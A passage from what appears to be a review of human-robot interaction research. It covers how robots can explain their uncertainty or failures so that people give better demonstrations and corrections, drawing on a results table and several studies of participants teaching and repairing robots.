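| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its current movement | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and it was the only condition in which the robot improved. The gain was small, though, and better demonstrations alone did not produce it. The software adjusted the βs only in this condition, because only this condition specified what people were supposed to focus on. Without the adjustment, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

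The explanation is still useful because a robot that has asked about the laptop can assume that the answer is about the laptop, which it couldn't do after a general request. The question therefore helped the software interpret the demonstrations at least as much as it helped people give them.

After the robot's explanation, nearly all participants reported focusing on the feature it had named, but after watching its current movement they often focused on the wrong feature. Watching a robot do something badly may not be enough for people to see what is wrong with its objective. Even so, five of the twelve participants preferred watching the movement and five preferred the explanation. Some of those who preferred watching found it easier to correct a specific path than an abstract uncertainty.

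The explanation left out what kind of demonstration would help. When the robot was unsure about the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far from it as possible, while others came closer than usual to show a safe working distance. The delivery robot could cause the same confusion by saying "I am not sure how to handle wet floors." One manager might lead it on a long detour, and another might show it a puddle that is safe to cross. Both would be reasonable, but they would push *w* in opposite directions.

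In the study, the explanation also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen which feature the first demonstrations neglected. The software had to find neglected features itself only in simulation, where asking about the features it picked generally led to better objectives than asking about random ones. If it named the wrong feature to a real user, the adjustment would give most weight to demonstrations of something the robot had already learned.

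### From one repair to the next failure

After fixing one failure with the help of an explanation, a person might be able to foresee or handle the next one alone. None of these studies asked people to predict the robot's next failure after a repair. Khanna and colleagues came closest by reducing the explanations given to two groups over four rounds. One group went from high to medium to low to no spoken explanation. The other dropped from high to low after the first round and stayed there.

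The published success rates for rounds 3 and 4 appear to be swapped, since reversing them makes them match the text. In round 3, the two groups that had been given other kinds of explanation were switched to low-level ones. In these groups, 45% and 64% of people resolved the place failure, compared with 18% in the group that had only ever heard low-level explanations. This suggests that people remembered some of what the robot had told them earlier, but with 11 people per group the difference was not significant.

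In round 4, the robot gave the first group only gestures, and the group's success rate for place failures fell to 18%. The robot had failed to place the same pen box in rounds 1 and 3, and had explained or at least named the problem then, but most people still did not put the box in the right place. However, the robot had also stopped asking for help, so some of them may have remembered the cause without realising that they were supposed to act.

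The *InterPReT* study hints at the same gap between correcting a robot and predicting what it will do. People who had taught a car with instructions and summaries did not have significantly higher expectations for its performance on new tracks than people who had only given demonstrations, although their cars did perform significantly better. However, they only rated performance in general and did not have to predict where the car would go wrong.

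Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people find a robot more predictable when it repeats the same failure than when it fails in a new way. Participants rated the robot as less intelligent after its second failure if that failure differed from the first. But the researchers asked participants only for their opinions of the robot and didn't ask them to predict its next mistake.

The 2021 experiment by Das and colleagues could answer the question with one more stage. Its participants saw explanations for all twelve failures in the second set, so their scores measure how well they did with help. A third set without explanations would show what they had learned. If the robot also paused just before each failure, the researchers could ask participants what was about to go wrong and whether moving an object would prevent it.
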